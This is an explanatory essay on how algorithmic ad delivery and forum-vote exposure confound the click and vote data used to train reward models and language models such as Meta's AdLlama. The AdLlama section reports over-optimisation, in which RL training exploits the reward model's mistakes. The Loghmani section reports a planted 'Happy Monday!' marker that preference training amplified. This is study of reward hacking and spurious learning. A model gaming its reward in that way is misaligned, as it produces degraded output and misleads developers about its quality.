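Burtch and colleagues could measure it because they had access to Meta's data. Three of the five authors are regular Meta employees who own stock in the company, and Burtch works there eight hours a week. The fifth, Brett Gordon, is at Northwestern University and also holds a position at Amazon. Meta has an interest in the reputation of its testing tools, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

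The researchers compared audiences on 86 characteristics. Fourteen were ordinary ones, such as age, gender, language and number of friends. The other 72 were the numbers in each user's embedding, a numerical summary of a person's characteristics and behaviour that Meta uses to rank ads. For each characteristic, they calculated a standardised difference:

(average among people shown A − average among people shown B) / standard deviation

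They treated a difference above 0.2, in either direction, as meaningful. For a yes-or-no characteristic that about half of people have, that is a gap of ten percentage points. On this scale, the gap in women's share between Detroit's domestic violence and patrol ads would be about 0.1 if counted by people and 0.2 by impressions.

In 3,204 Lift tests, only 0.16% of the differences between test and control groups were above 0.2. About 5% were statistically significant at the 5% level, which is what we would expect by chance. This is good evidence that Meta's randomisation works and that a Lift test can measure the effect of one campaign. But the researchers compared each campaign's test group with its own control group, not with another campaign's audience, so the results don't address Braun and Schwartz's objection to comparing the lifts of two ads.

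The researchers also examined 181,890 A/B tests, and 22% of the differences between the two ads' audiences were above 0.2. Some of this is noise, since the sample included tests with as few as 30 recorded impressions per ad. In a test that small, two random samples from the same population would differ by more than 0.2 on a given characteristic over 40% of the time. But a quarter of the differences were statistically significant, five times the proportion expected by chance.

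The results support Braun and Schwartz's suspicion about hidden characteristics. About 14% of the differences in ordinary characteristics exceeded 0.2, compared with 24% of the differences in the embedding. An advertiser who checked only age and gender would miss most of what Meta knows about how the audiences differ.

Many advertisers deliberately change more than the message, for example by giving the two ads different budgets or audiences. The researchers therefore looked separately at 46,912 tests in which both ads had the same objective, audience, budget and bidding settings:

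| Advertiser's objective | Number of tests | Standardised differences above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 612 | 5.1% |
| Conversions | 8,173 | 14.4% |
| Leads | 1,227 | 22.9% |
| Engagement | 20,865 | 27.6% |
| Traffic | 16,035 | 28.8% |

Awareness covers objectives such as reach, while the others aim for some action by the user. Matching the settings helped little with tests that aimed for engagement or traffic, which made up almost four-fifths of the matched tests. These are also the tests that someone learning from clicks would be most likely to use.

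To see whether stricter settings could prevent the problem, Burtch and colleagues narrowed the awareness tests to those that compared single, still images and showed each person the ad about once. Only three tests remained, with no differences above 0.2 and about as many statistically significant differences as chance would produce. The researchers found 17 more such tests from the previous two years, in which about 3% of differences were above 0.2. They also reported a test that one of them had run with five ads, all shown only in the Facebook news feed, and again found no sign of imbalance.

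These 21 tests are the best evidence that an advertiser can largely avoid divergent delivery. The balance doesn't seem to have depended on the ads being equally appealing, since one ad had a significantly higher click-through rate in nine of the 20 tests run by advertisers. But the sample is very small, and a threshold of 0.2 isn't strict enough to guarantee a fair comparison. If Quants were 42% of the people shown Words and 52% of those shown Numbers, the standardised difference would be about 0.2, and Words' lead would shrink from 3.2 to 1.1.

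### Why the two sides draw different conclusions

Burtch and colleagues call the mixing of message and audience "a purposeful feature of Meta's A/B tests". An advertiser who plans to run the winning ad on Meta will use Meta's algorithm to deliver it, so it makes sense to test the message and audience together. If Numbers gets a better result with the audience Meta finds for it, the advertiser may not care that each person who saw it would have responded better to Words.

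Braun and Schwartz agree, and advise such advertisers to continue using the tools. But they warn that the algorithm may change after the test because it keeps learning which people respond to which ads.

The same result misleads anyone who wants to know which message people prefer. In the example, Words has the larger effect on both Poets and Quants, so a learner that took the test as evidence of their preferences would be wrong about both groups. Companies make a similar mistake when they use online tests to choose ads for other media. Braun and Schwartz describe a Fortune 500 company that picks elements of its television ads this way because proper experiments on television are so difficult. If 40% of its viewers were Quants and everyone saw the same ad, Words would have a lift of 19.6 and Numbers a lift of 16.4, but the company would choose Numbers because of the online test.

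Researchers disagree about whether an advertiser can remove the algorithm's influence. Orazi and Johnston (2020) recommended choosing "reach" as the objective. Braun and Schwartz call such claims "at best, conjecture" and point out that the audiences in Orazi and Johnston's own tests were unbalanced. Burtch and colleagues attribute the imbalance to a different setting, which let Meta choose where each ad appeared. Facebook and Instagram have different users, so the ads could reach different people even under the same objective.

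Burtch and colleagues' later tests weaken Braun and Schwartz's claim that advertisers can't control balance. But choosing the reach objective isn't enough to ensure it. The matched awareness tests still had more imbalance than chance would produce, and in the audit of Domino's and Instacart job ads, gender gaps shrank but didn't disappear under the reach objective. Burtch and colleagues warn that no configuration guarantees balance and that researchers shouldn't treat an A/B test alone as definitive evidence.

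They suggest that outsiders compare the two audiences by gender and age, and be suspicious if any t-statistic is above 1.5. (Read a t-statistic like the Z in the audit of job ads; the usual threshold is about 2.) In the matched awareness tests, once the t-statistic for a visible characteristic passed 1.5, imbalances in hidden characteristics became more common than chance would predict. A test with every t-statistic below 1.5 could still be unbalanced in ways the advertiser can't see.

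Platforms could make this easier by offering a test that shows both ads to the same mix of people. Braun and Schwartz doubt they will, because showing each ad to the people most likely to respond earns money for both the platform and the advertiser. An insider at one major platform recalled hearing that switching off divergent delivery for tests would take two to three years of engineering work.

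### Experiments that weren't randomised

Academic researchers have also relied on platforms to run experiments on what persuades people. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested Facebook ads designed for different personalities, such as extraverts and introverts. Ads that matched the audience's personality got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than ads that didn't match or weren't personalised.

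The researchers ran the ads as separate campaigns, without using Facebook's A/B tool to divide the users. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson responded in 2018 that the study's data showed signs of divergent delivery. If Facebook showed the matching ads to more of the people who click on almost any cosmetics ad, the matching ads would get more clicks even if personality had no effect on anyone's response. The original researchers replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results.

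The critics' objection shows that the study can't cleanly separate the effect of psychological targeting from the effect of Facebook's choice of viewers, but it doesn't show that the targeting fails. They recommended that future studies use the platform's A/B tool. Braun and Schwartz's Detroit test showed that using the tool wasn't enough, because the audiences differed even when the researchers used it as intended. Gordon later co-wrote the Meta study that looked for settings under which the tool might be enough.

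*On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025) reviews 133 published studies that used the platforms' testing tools. Researchers wrongly described most of the studies as randomised experiments and wrongly claimed that most of the findings showed cause and effect. These errors had not become much less common over time. Braun and Schwartz acknowledge that they, too, followed what seemed the best advice available when they ran the Detroit test.

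David Hardisty, who co-wrote the review, warns in UBC Sauder's *Facebook is constantly experimenting on consumers* (2025) that an ad may get a lot of clicks because Facebook has found a small group of people who love it. A company that redesigned its products to match the ad could put off most of its customers.

### A test that takes the precautions

In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) used Meta's A/B tool to study how comments under a post affect people who see it. They worked with Color of Change, a US racial justice organisation, on a post about environmental justice. All four versions of the post had the same image, text and link, but each had either no visible comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. They showed these versions to about 1.05 million Facebook users in 18 groups of postcodes.

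To limit divergent delivery, they gave each version the same budget, launched all the ads together, chose reach as the objective, and tried to show each person the ad only once. They also spent enough to reach nearly everyone they were targeting, which addresses the problem most directly because an algorithm can't select who sees an ad if it has to show the ad to everyone. By their most conservative estimate, the ads reached over 95% of the potential audience.

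The four audiences were almost identical on the characteristics that Donati and Song could check. Men made up between 52.2% and 52.5% of each, and the age groups matched just as closely. Overall, 57% of the people reached were aged 25 to 44, compared with 44% of Meta's adult users in the US. That may reflect who lives in those areas, or the ads may have reached slightly less of the audience than the estimate suggests. All four versions had the same skew, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them, but the results might not hold for the whole country.

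Donati and Song were more cautious about an earlier campaign, which they had run to collect the comments. It used the same A/B tool to show posts on five issues to about 135,000 people, but it aimed for engagement, so Facebook chose people it expected to engage with each post. They therefore did not claim that the posts caused the differences in engagement between the issues.

In the main test, the version with opposing comments got 43% more reactions, comments and shares than the version with none, and 15% more clicks on the link. Supportive comments had little effect on either. Because of the precautions, the comments are much more likely to have caused these differences than the choice of viewers.

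Donati and Song also ran a survey experiment in which they randomly assigned people to see similar posts and comments, then gave them the chance to donate to Color of Change. Opposing comments reduced donations by 7.2% and made people view the organisation less favourably. If Color of Change had chosen the version with the most engagement in the Facebook test, it would have picked the one that reduced its support.

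## What does a language model learn from advertising clicks?

Meta has used clicks on Facebook ads to train a language model that writes ad text. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the model, called AdLlama, and report a large 2024 trial. All five authors are current or former Meta employees.

### From clicks to ad text

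AdLlama works inside Text Generation, a tool Meta offers advertisers as they set up an ad. The advertiser writes ad text, and the model suggests other versions. The advertiser can edit or ignore the suggestions, and run up to five texts with the same ad.

When Meta launched the tool in November 2023, its model had learned to imitate rewritten ads. A larger language model had written the examples, following instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question", and Meta later added examples written by human contractors. The examples contained no information about whether Facebook users would respond to the ads.

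The researchers took their preference data from an older feature, Multiple Text Options, which lets advertisers write several texts for one ad while the image, title and targeting stay the same. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions each. They paired texts from the same ad and labelled the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred. This gave them about 7 million pairs of human-written texts.

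They trained a reward model on these pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section, with thousands of users' clicks replacing one labeller's pick. They also tried training a model to predict each text's click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

On pairs held out from training, the reward model gave the recorded winner the higher score about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Noise in the labels probably explains part of the low accuracy. Suppose two texts have true click-through rates of 3.0% and 3.2%. With 2,000 impressions each, the weaker text would get more clicks about 36% of the time by chance. Even a model that always picked the better text would then agree with the recorded winner only 64% of the time.

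In the final stage, the language model rewrites an existing ad, the reward model scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring texts more likely. The aim is to maximise the average of:

r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y)

Here x is the original ad, y is the new text and r is the reward model's score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the language model's probabilities for different texts have moved from those of a reference model. β and α set the strength of the two penalties. The researchers added the length penalty because the model tended to write texts that were too long.

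The penalties didn't fully solve the problem. The reward score kept rising, but after a certain number of training steps the model began to write irrelevant or repetitive text. Jiang and colleagues attributed this to over-optimisation, in which training exploits the reward model's mistakes. They chose which checkpoint (saved version of the model) to use by tracking scores from a second reward model, trained on a different part of the data, and by asking people to compare a small number of texts. The second reward model could expose mistakes specific to the first one's data, but not errors present throughout the click data, because it would have learned those too.

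### The ten-week trial

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to use either AdLlama or the improved imitation model. They counted clicks on all the ads each advertiser created in that period that were meant to prompt an immediate response, such as a purchase or a sign-up. AdLlama raised the click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.0296). The 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the trial gives better evidence that AdLlama helped than of how much it helped.

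Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations (an average of 19.9, compared with 16.8) but about the same number of ads. They were apparently more willing to use its suggestions.

This is sound evidence about the deployed system as a whole. Random assignment made the two groups of advertisers alike apart from chance differences, and the researchers found no significant imbalance in any of 13 characteristics, including past click-through rate and industry. Everything else happened as it would in ordinary use: advertisers accepted or rejected the suggestions, Meta's delivery algorithm chose the viewers, and users decided whether to click.

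The trial doesn't show why clicks increased. AdLlama's wording may have been more persuasive, or the extra variations may have given the delivery algorithm more texts to choose from for each person. The new wording may also have led the algorithm to show the ads to people who click more. The trial randomised advertisers, not the users who saw each text, so it can't separate these explanations.

Advertisers in the two groups also competed in the same auctions. If ads from the AdLlama group reached some likely clickers who would otherwise have seen a control advertiser's ad, the difference between the groups overstates how much Facebook's total clicks would rise if every advertiser had AdLlama.

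### Who saw each text?

Jiang and colleagues argue that the difference in click-through rate between paired texts can be attributed "directly to the ad body text" because the texts were identical in every other way. That attribution would be justified if the same mix of people had seen both texts, but the tool that produced the data doesn't ensure this. According to the paper, it "automatically tests and optimizes" to find the most engaging version.

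Other descriptions suggest that the tool matches texts to people. MarTech's launch report, *Responsive ads come to Facebook with Multiple Text Optimization*, explains that Facebook serves whichever combination it predicts will do best, and that the feature is separate from its A/B tests. Social Media Examiner wrote that the algorithm chooses the best option for each user. Jon Loomer's *How Many Primary Text Variations Should You Provide?* quotes a message in Meta's interface saying that more texts will help "personalize your ad for each person who sees it".

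Suppose the bookshop runs text A, about a prize-winning novel, and text B, about half-price paperbacks. These are the chances that each kind of person would click:

| | Keen readers (20% of the audience) | Everyone else (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text A | 6% | 1% |
| Text B | 5% | 2% |

If the platform shows each person the text they are more likely to click, keen readers see A and everyone else sees B. The log then records a click-through rate of 6% for A and 2% for B, so A would be labeled the better text in the training data. If the whole audience had seen both texts, the rates would have been 2.0% for A and 2.6% for B.

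The gap in the log is the sum of two parts:

wording: Σ P(type | shown A) × [response(type, A) − response(type, B)]

audience: Σ [P(type | shown A) − P(type | shown B)] × response(type, B)

The first part is the effect of the wording on the people who saw A (6% − 5%, or one percentage point). The second is the difference between the two audiences' responses to the same text, B (5% − 2%, or three points). AdLlama's reward model receives the text but no information about who saw it, so its score for the text includes both parts.

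If Facebook assigned audiences to texts at random, the effect of favourable audiences would mostly average out over 7 million pairs. But Facebook uses an ad's content to choose its viewers, as Ali and colleagues showed with their invisible pictures. If it also uses wording this way and regularly shows literary language to keen readers, the reward model will give literary language a high score, and more data will only make that score more consistent. The 57% accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the test pairs came from the same tool and would contain the same audience effects.

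The minimum of 2,000 impressions could add to the problem. A text that Facebook soon stopped showing would never reach the minimum, so the data would over-represent pairs in which Facebook kept showing both texts, perhaps because they suited different people.

Elsewhere, Jiang and colleagues describe click-through rate as a summary of how an ad interacts with "both the delivery system and Facebook users". This better describes what their reward model learned from. The paper doesn't report the mix of people who saw each text, so the size of the audience effect is unknown.

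Burtch and colleagues found divergent delivery in many of Meta's A/B tests, but those tests can't show how much the audiences differed within AdLlama's pairs. The audiences could have differed more in AdLlama's data, because Multiple Text Options can choose between texts for the same person, while an A/B test makes each user eligible for only one of the ads. They could also have differed less, because AdLlama's pairs differed only in their body text, while the ads in A/B tests often have different pictures or settings.

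### When clicks are the goal

Burtch and colleagues' defence of Meta's A/B tests also applies to AdLlama's reward. If the same delivery algorithm will choose the viewers again, a reward that reflects both wording and audience may be the right target. In the bookshop example, showing each person the more suitable text gives an overall click-through rate of 2.8%, higher than either text would get if everyone saw it.

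The trial supports this defence, because training on the mixed reward raised click-through rates on Facebook. But it can't show that the reward measured persuasion, because a model that had learned only to write texts that Facebook shows to frequent clickers might also have done well.

The defence also depends on which other texts the advertiser runs. Text A got its 6% rate because everyone else saw B. If the model learned to write every version in the style of A, and the bookshop still wanted to reach its whole audience, the shop's overall click-through rate would fall from 2.8% to 2.0%. The trial makes it unlikely that AdLlama did this on a large scale.

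The defence would fail if the goal changed. Jiang and colleagues treat clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to give a reliable signal. They also suggest using their method to rewrite messages for public campaigns, such as those on vaccination. A health agency needs to persuade people who rarely click on anything, so wording that scored well because it reached frequent clickers could be the wrong choice. Learning what people value is even further from the goal of getting clicks.

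The defence also fails if the audience changes, as it does when companies use online tests to choose television ads. On a poster seen by the bookshop's whole audience, B would do better than A.

Moving to another platform could also change the audience, because its algorithm might show the same text to different people. Facebook itself has changed since Meta trained AdLlama. Meta said that improvements to its ad ranking produced 8.3% more ad clicks on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results*). Audience effects in AdLlama's training data may therefore be out of date. If a text persuaded everyone who saw it, its advantage would be more likely to survive such changes.

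### Other models trained on responses

The basic idea is older than AdLlama. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising*, a 2023 survey, credits Hughes and colleagues with pioneering it in 2019, using predicted click-through rate as the reward. *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements* describes how Microsoft later used reinforcement learning to write ads for its search engine, Bing.

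Some newer systems avoid the problem in AdLlama's data by randomising who sees each text. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write product titles for a large shopping platform. The platform showed each item's competing titles with equal probability, so their audiences differed only by chance, though the platform may still have chosen who saw the item at all.

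Noise was still a serious problem. A model trained on items with 100 page views or fewer ranked 52.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 57.6% for a model trained on items with more than 500. The researchers then generated more varied titles and gave more weight to large differences that recurred in a parallel test. Since late 2024, their system has raised click-through rates by 1.11% compared with human-written titles.

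Lee, Samson and colleagues at Meta (2026) also used randomised data in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, training a ranking model only on comparisons within randomised experiments. They used the ranking model's scores to guide an existing language model as it revised its drafts, rather than to retrain it, and then tested the results on real users.

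The main test compared 50 versions of a promotional email sent to 5.1 million people. The best of the 40 AI-refined versions had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best of the 10 human ones. Part of that gap may come from there being four times as many AI-refined versions, since they made up 80% of the top ten and 80% of all versions tested. The version the ranking model rated highest placed 43rd by open rate.

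Randomised data didn't prevent over-optimisation either. When Lee and colleagues scored the revised texts with a separate reward model, the average gain fell from 0.355 after one round of revision to 0.160 after three. They don't claim that their ranking model would work unchanged for other platforms, advertisers or objectives.

At the Chinese search company Baidu, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RELATE*, measured what happens to the text itself when a model trains on predicted responses. Their model writes search ads, and its reward includes the predicted chance that a person will both click and take a further step, such as making a purchase. They compared versions with different rewards after the same amount of training:

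| Reward | Predicted response rate | Diversity | Accuracy, relevance and compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Predicted response added | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| Full system | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Adding the response reward more than tripled the predicted response rate, but the ads became more repetitive and less accurate or relevant. The full system, which also rewards diversity and quality, reversed that damage but lost most of the predicted gain. In live use, it raised the actual response rate by 9.19% over Baidu's older system.

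Researchers have begun to apply this kind of training to a chatbot's answers as well. *LLM-Auction* (2025) trains a language model to insert ads into its replies, with predicted click-through rate as part of the reward. The clicks in that study came from a second language model simulating users.

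## What do language models learn from forum votes and chat feedback?

Votes on answers in online forums seem to be better evidence of what people prefer than clicks on ads, because voters are usually trying to judge the answer, while people who click on an ad may only be curious. But an answer's vote total also depends on how many people saw it, when they saw it and what score it already had. Researchers have taken votes mostly from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and Reddit, which hosts discussion boards called subreddits.

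### Turning votes into comparisons

The AI company Anthropic tried training on forum votes early on because careful human feedback is expensive. A typical set of human comparisons contained thousands or tens of thousands of pairs, while public websites could supply millions. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added a training stage in which a reward model learns from website data before it learns from a small set of human comparisons.

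For Stack Exchange, they gave each answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer

Answers with more downvotes than upvotes scored −1. Because of the logarithm, each extra point takes about twice as many votes. An answer with 7 upvotes scores 3 and one with 15 scores 4, so acceptance by the questioner adds about as much as doubling the votes. The researchers then paired differently scored answers to the same question, which gave them 5.8 million training pairs. They added 1.1 million pairs from Reddit, where the comment with more upvotes counted as better, and 1.4 million from Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism.

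When only 500 human comparisons were available for later training, models with more than about a billion parameters did significantly better if they had first gone through the extra stage of training on website data. The tests ranged from judging summaries to answering questions about ethics, so some of what the models learned from the website data carried over to quite different tasks.

The exact ranking carried over less well. Again with 500 comparisons, accuracy was about five percentage points higher when the researchers converted each ranked pair into one example of a good text and one of a bad text. Askell and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned one site's exact ranking has to unlearn it when the next task ranks things differently. They tested this with rankings of meaningless symbols and found that training first on a badly scrambled order could be worse than no extra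 training.

In 2022, Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues released the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 subreddits, on topics from cooking to legal advice. Researchers still use it. *VPO* (2024) describes a method that uses the comments' vote scores to set how strongly a model should prefer one comment in a pair to the other. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports experiments on the subreddits about academia, baking, engineering and philosophy.

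Newer collections also use votes. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes one that includes upvotes on Reddit jokes and short stories, along with 23,498 Stack Overflow answers, about 7,100 of which won a bounty. However, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) rates forum data as less useful for modelling people's preferences in general. None of these research projects shows how much commercial chatbots learn from votes.

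### What goes into a score

Suppose someone asks a forum how to get rust off a bicycle chain. The first answer appears within minutes, and 5% of its 1,000 readers upvote it. A second appears that evening, and 10% of its 300 readers upvote it. The first ends up with 50 votes and the second with 30. Under the Stack Exchange formula they score 6 and 5, so the training data would label the first answer as better, even though readers of the second were twice as likely to upvote it. A vote total, unlike a click-through rate, doesn't account for how many people saw the item.

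Ranking can widen an early answer's lead in votes. If the forum puts the highest-scoring answer at the top, more people read that answer and vote for it.

People's votes also depend on the votes a comment already has. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly gave some new comments on a social news site a single upvote, gave others a single downvote, and left the rest alone. The first person to see a comment with the extra upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and these comments finished with scores 25% higher on average. The downvotes had no matching effect, because later users tended to correct them.

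Comments received the extra vote at random, so their higher scores can't reflect higher quality. On average, a comment that would have finished with 40 points finished with 50 because of that one vote. The size of this effect varied by topic and may be different on Stack Exchange or Reddit, but it means that the votes on a comment are not independent judgements.

### What posting times can correct

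The Stanford dataset's creators used posting times to limit the advantage of being early. According to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), they counted one comment as preferred to another only if it had more votes and was not posted earlier. They would therefore not use the two answers about the bicycle chain as a training pair, because the answer with more votes was posted first. If the evening answer had reached 60 votes, they would have kept the pair, because the later answer would have had more votes.

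This rule removes the most obvious unfair wins, but time on the page is only a rough guide to how many people saw a comment. A comment posted just as a thread becomes popular may get more readers in an hour than an older one got overnight. The rule also doesn't correct for the influence of earlier votes.

Because the winner in each pair is never the older comment, anything typical of later comments becomes associated with winning. If people who arrive late often begin with "As others have said", a reward model could learn that this phrase makes a comment better. The same could happen with length. *Data Checklist* (2024) reports that some of the information that helps a model predict the winner in this dataset lies only in the comments' relative lengths. Readers may prefer comments of a certain length, or late commenters may write more or less than early ones.

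### "Happy Monday!"

In *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, Loghmani (2025) tested whether a language model would pick up a pattern of this kind. He used votes from Academia Stack Exchange, a forum about university life, where answers posted on Mondays score significantly higher than answers posted on Fridays. Higher traffic early in the week is a more likely explanation than better answers, because question scores and view counts follow the same weekly pattern.

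Loghmani then planted a marker by adding "Happy Monday!" to the start of every answer posted on a Monday. He trained a small language model on the altered data in two stages. It first learned to imitate answers, then learned from pairs of answers in which the one with more votes counted as better. The second stage used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model itself without training a separate reward model. He counted how often the two words appeared when the model answered 3,000 new questions:

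| Model | Answers containing "Happy" | Answers containing "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| After imitation training | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| After preference training | 21.2% | 11.8% |

Imitation training made the model use the greeting more, as expected, because about one in seven of the answers it imitated included it. Learning from votes raised the rate further, to 21.2%, even though a greeting does nothing to improve an answer.

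The votes did very little to encourage this. In training pairs with exactly one answer from a Monday, that answer won 958 times and lost 887 times. Even if Monday made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten. The model may have greatly amplified a faint signal, or preference training may have made the greeting more common for some unrelated reason. Repeating the experiment with the greeting on a random seventh of the answers would help distinguish these explanations. If "Happy" became just as common, the weekday votes would not be the cause.

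The Monday effect arose because people visit the forum more on some days than on others, not because an algorithm steered them. The experiment is about how exposure could influence a model through votes, whatever caused the exposure. On a feed that promotes confident posts, confident wording would get more views and therefore more votes, without anyone planting a marker. A model could then learn to sound confident for the same reason that this one may have learned to say "Happy Monday!".

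### One headline or two

Distorted data can still be useful, and Loghmani also measured how useful it is, using an archive of headline tests from the news site Upworthy. Upworthy showed different versions of the same story to randomly chosen readers, so the archive records which headline attracted more clicks. He used 17,682 tests in which only the headline varied.

Some models learned from 24,842 pairs of headlines that Upworthy had tested against each other. Others learned from a single headline per test and its click-through rate, as if Upworthy had published only one headline for each story. All the models then had to pick the winner in each of 8,387 pairs from other tests.

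The largest model scored 0.82 when trained on pairs from randomised comparisons and 0.74 when trained on single headlines. These scores are areas under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1, not percentages of pairs ranked correctly. Training on single headlines therefore gave three-quarters of the improvement over guessing that training on pairs gave.

The gap of 0.08 is hard to interpret. The single-headline models had only about 26% as many headlines to learn from, which probably explains part of it. But they also had an advantage over models trained on an ordinary log, because a random sample of that day's readers had seen each headline. If a delivery algorithm had shown each headline to the people most likely to click, the single-headline models might have done much worse.

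Upworthy's click-through rates rose and fell from month to month, and the single-headline models in the experiment partly learned these swings instead of what made a headline good. A penalty that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely reduced the problem. But choosing the penalty by how well the model predicted click-through rates in held-out data gave a much weaker penalty than the one that was best for picking winners.

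A company with only its own log would choose the weaker penalty, because the held-out data contain the same monthly swings as the training data. AdLlama's test pairs had a similar weakness. Loghmani proposes a correction, DeconfoundLM, which tries to subtract such influences before training.

### When users write the questions

Chatbot developers can also ask users to compare answers directly. Users write their own questions, so no recommender decides which ones they see. But people who ask different questions may want different kinds of answers. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics and like jargon.

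They draw the problem as a causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

C → X → Y, Y′

C, X, Y → R and C, X, Y′ → R′

R, R′ → L

C stands for the relevant facts about the user, such as their expertise or goals. It affects the user's prompt X, which in turn affects the two answers, Y and Y′. The user's hidden reward for each answer, R or R′, depends on the prompt, the answer and C, and the two rewards determine the recorded choice L. C is a confounder because it influences both what the user judges and how they judge it. If a researcher assigned prompts at random, the arrow from C to X would disappear. People would still disagree about the answers, but their disagreements would no longer correlate with the topics.

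To measure the damage, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used an Anthropic dataset with two parts. In one part, people asked a chatbot for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the less harmful one. Other researchers had since added artificial labels to predict which answer someone with the opposite aim would have chosen, so every pair had one label for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

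Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could then control how closely aims and prompts went together, using a parameter called ρ (rho):

ρ = P(the type of prompt matches the user's aim)

At ρ = 0.5 there is no link between the two. At ρ = 1 the aim completely determines the type of prompt, as in the original dataset. They trained reward models at six values of ρ, with 30,000 examples each, and tested them on both matching and mismatched cases. In a mismatched case, for example, the model has to predict which reply to a harmful prompt would be preferred by someone who cares only about helpfulness. These are the percentages of choices that the models predicted correctly:

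| ρ | Basic model, matching | Basic model, mismatched | Two-headed model, mismatched | Adversarial model, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.9 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| 0.6 | 61.3 | 59.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 |
| 0.7 | 62.5 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 |
| 0.8 | 63.7 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| 0.9 | 64.2 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 1.0 | 64.1 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

As ρ rises, the basic model gets better at matching cases and worse at mismatched ones, where its accuracy falls to not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who tested it only on feedback collected in the usual way would see an improvement.

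The remedy they tested, the adversarial model, builds on the two-headed model, which turns each prompt and answer into a shared numerical summary and scores that summary separately for each aim. The adversarial version adds a network trained to predict the user's aim from the summary, while the rest of the model is trained to produce summaries that make this prediction difficult. This should remove clues about the type of prompt while keeping whatever makes an answer helpful or harmless.

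The method worked well while some mismatched examples remained in the training data. It beat the basic model on mismatched cases by 4.6 percentage points at ρ = 0.8 and by 3 points at ρ = 0.9, where about 3,000 of the 30,000 examples were mismatched. At ρ = 1, with no mismatched examples, it did slightly worse than the basic model. If everyone who cares about helpfulness asks only harmless questions, the data don't show how they would judge answers to harmful ones.

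Training with this remedy also requires information about each user's aim, which a chatbot's developer usually doesn't have. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge this, and suggest asking users to explain their choices or inferring their aims from other information about them. They would also prefer developers to vary prompts and answers deliberately instead of relying on whatever feedback comes in. But people might then have to judge answers to questions they would never have asked, and they may not know what a good answer looks like.

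This problem is self-selection, meaning that users choose what to judge, and it differs from selection by a platform. A platform can record the probability that its algorithm shows someone a post, or show some posts at random. A chatbot's developer can also randomise which answers users see, but nobody controls which questions users ask, such as whether a surgeon asks about stitches.

Even if every user had the same aim, their choices between answers might not reveal what they value. When the more truthful answer usually also follows instructions better, few choices show which quality people care about. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated people who cared three times as much about whether an answer followed instructions as about whether it was true. They varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training data, then tested the reward model on pairs in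 which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. The model correctly predicted 64.5% of these choices when the qualities were uncorrelated in training, and 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. The correlation is 0.63 in the real dataset behind the experiment.

### Training on popular posts

Likes and replies can also affect a language model when developers use them to choose text for it to imitate. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, using posts from Twitter (now X). Their "junk" set contained short posts with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, and their control set contained long posts with none. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

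They gave four existing models further training on one set or the other, followed by the same brief training in following instructions. These are the models' scores out of 100 on school science questions, with step-by-step reasoning, and on finding and using information in long texts:

| Model | Science, control | Science, junk | Long texts, control | Long texts, junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 | 57.2 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
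| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.0 | 83.5 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 38.1 | 31.4 | 67.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 90.3 | 86.4 | 94.1 | 93.3 |

All four models did worse after training on the popular posts, though by very different amounts. The paper's most striking figures come from Llama 3, the most sensitive of the four. On a personality test, its psychopathy score rose from 39.7 with the control posts to 75.7 with the junk, while Qwen 2.5 7B's rose from 0.3 to 1.1. After the junk training, Llama 3 gave most of its wrong answers to science questions without any reasoning, which is how people tend to write in short posts.

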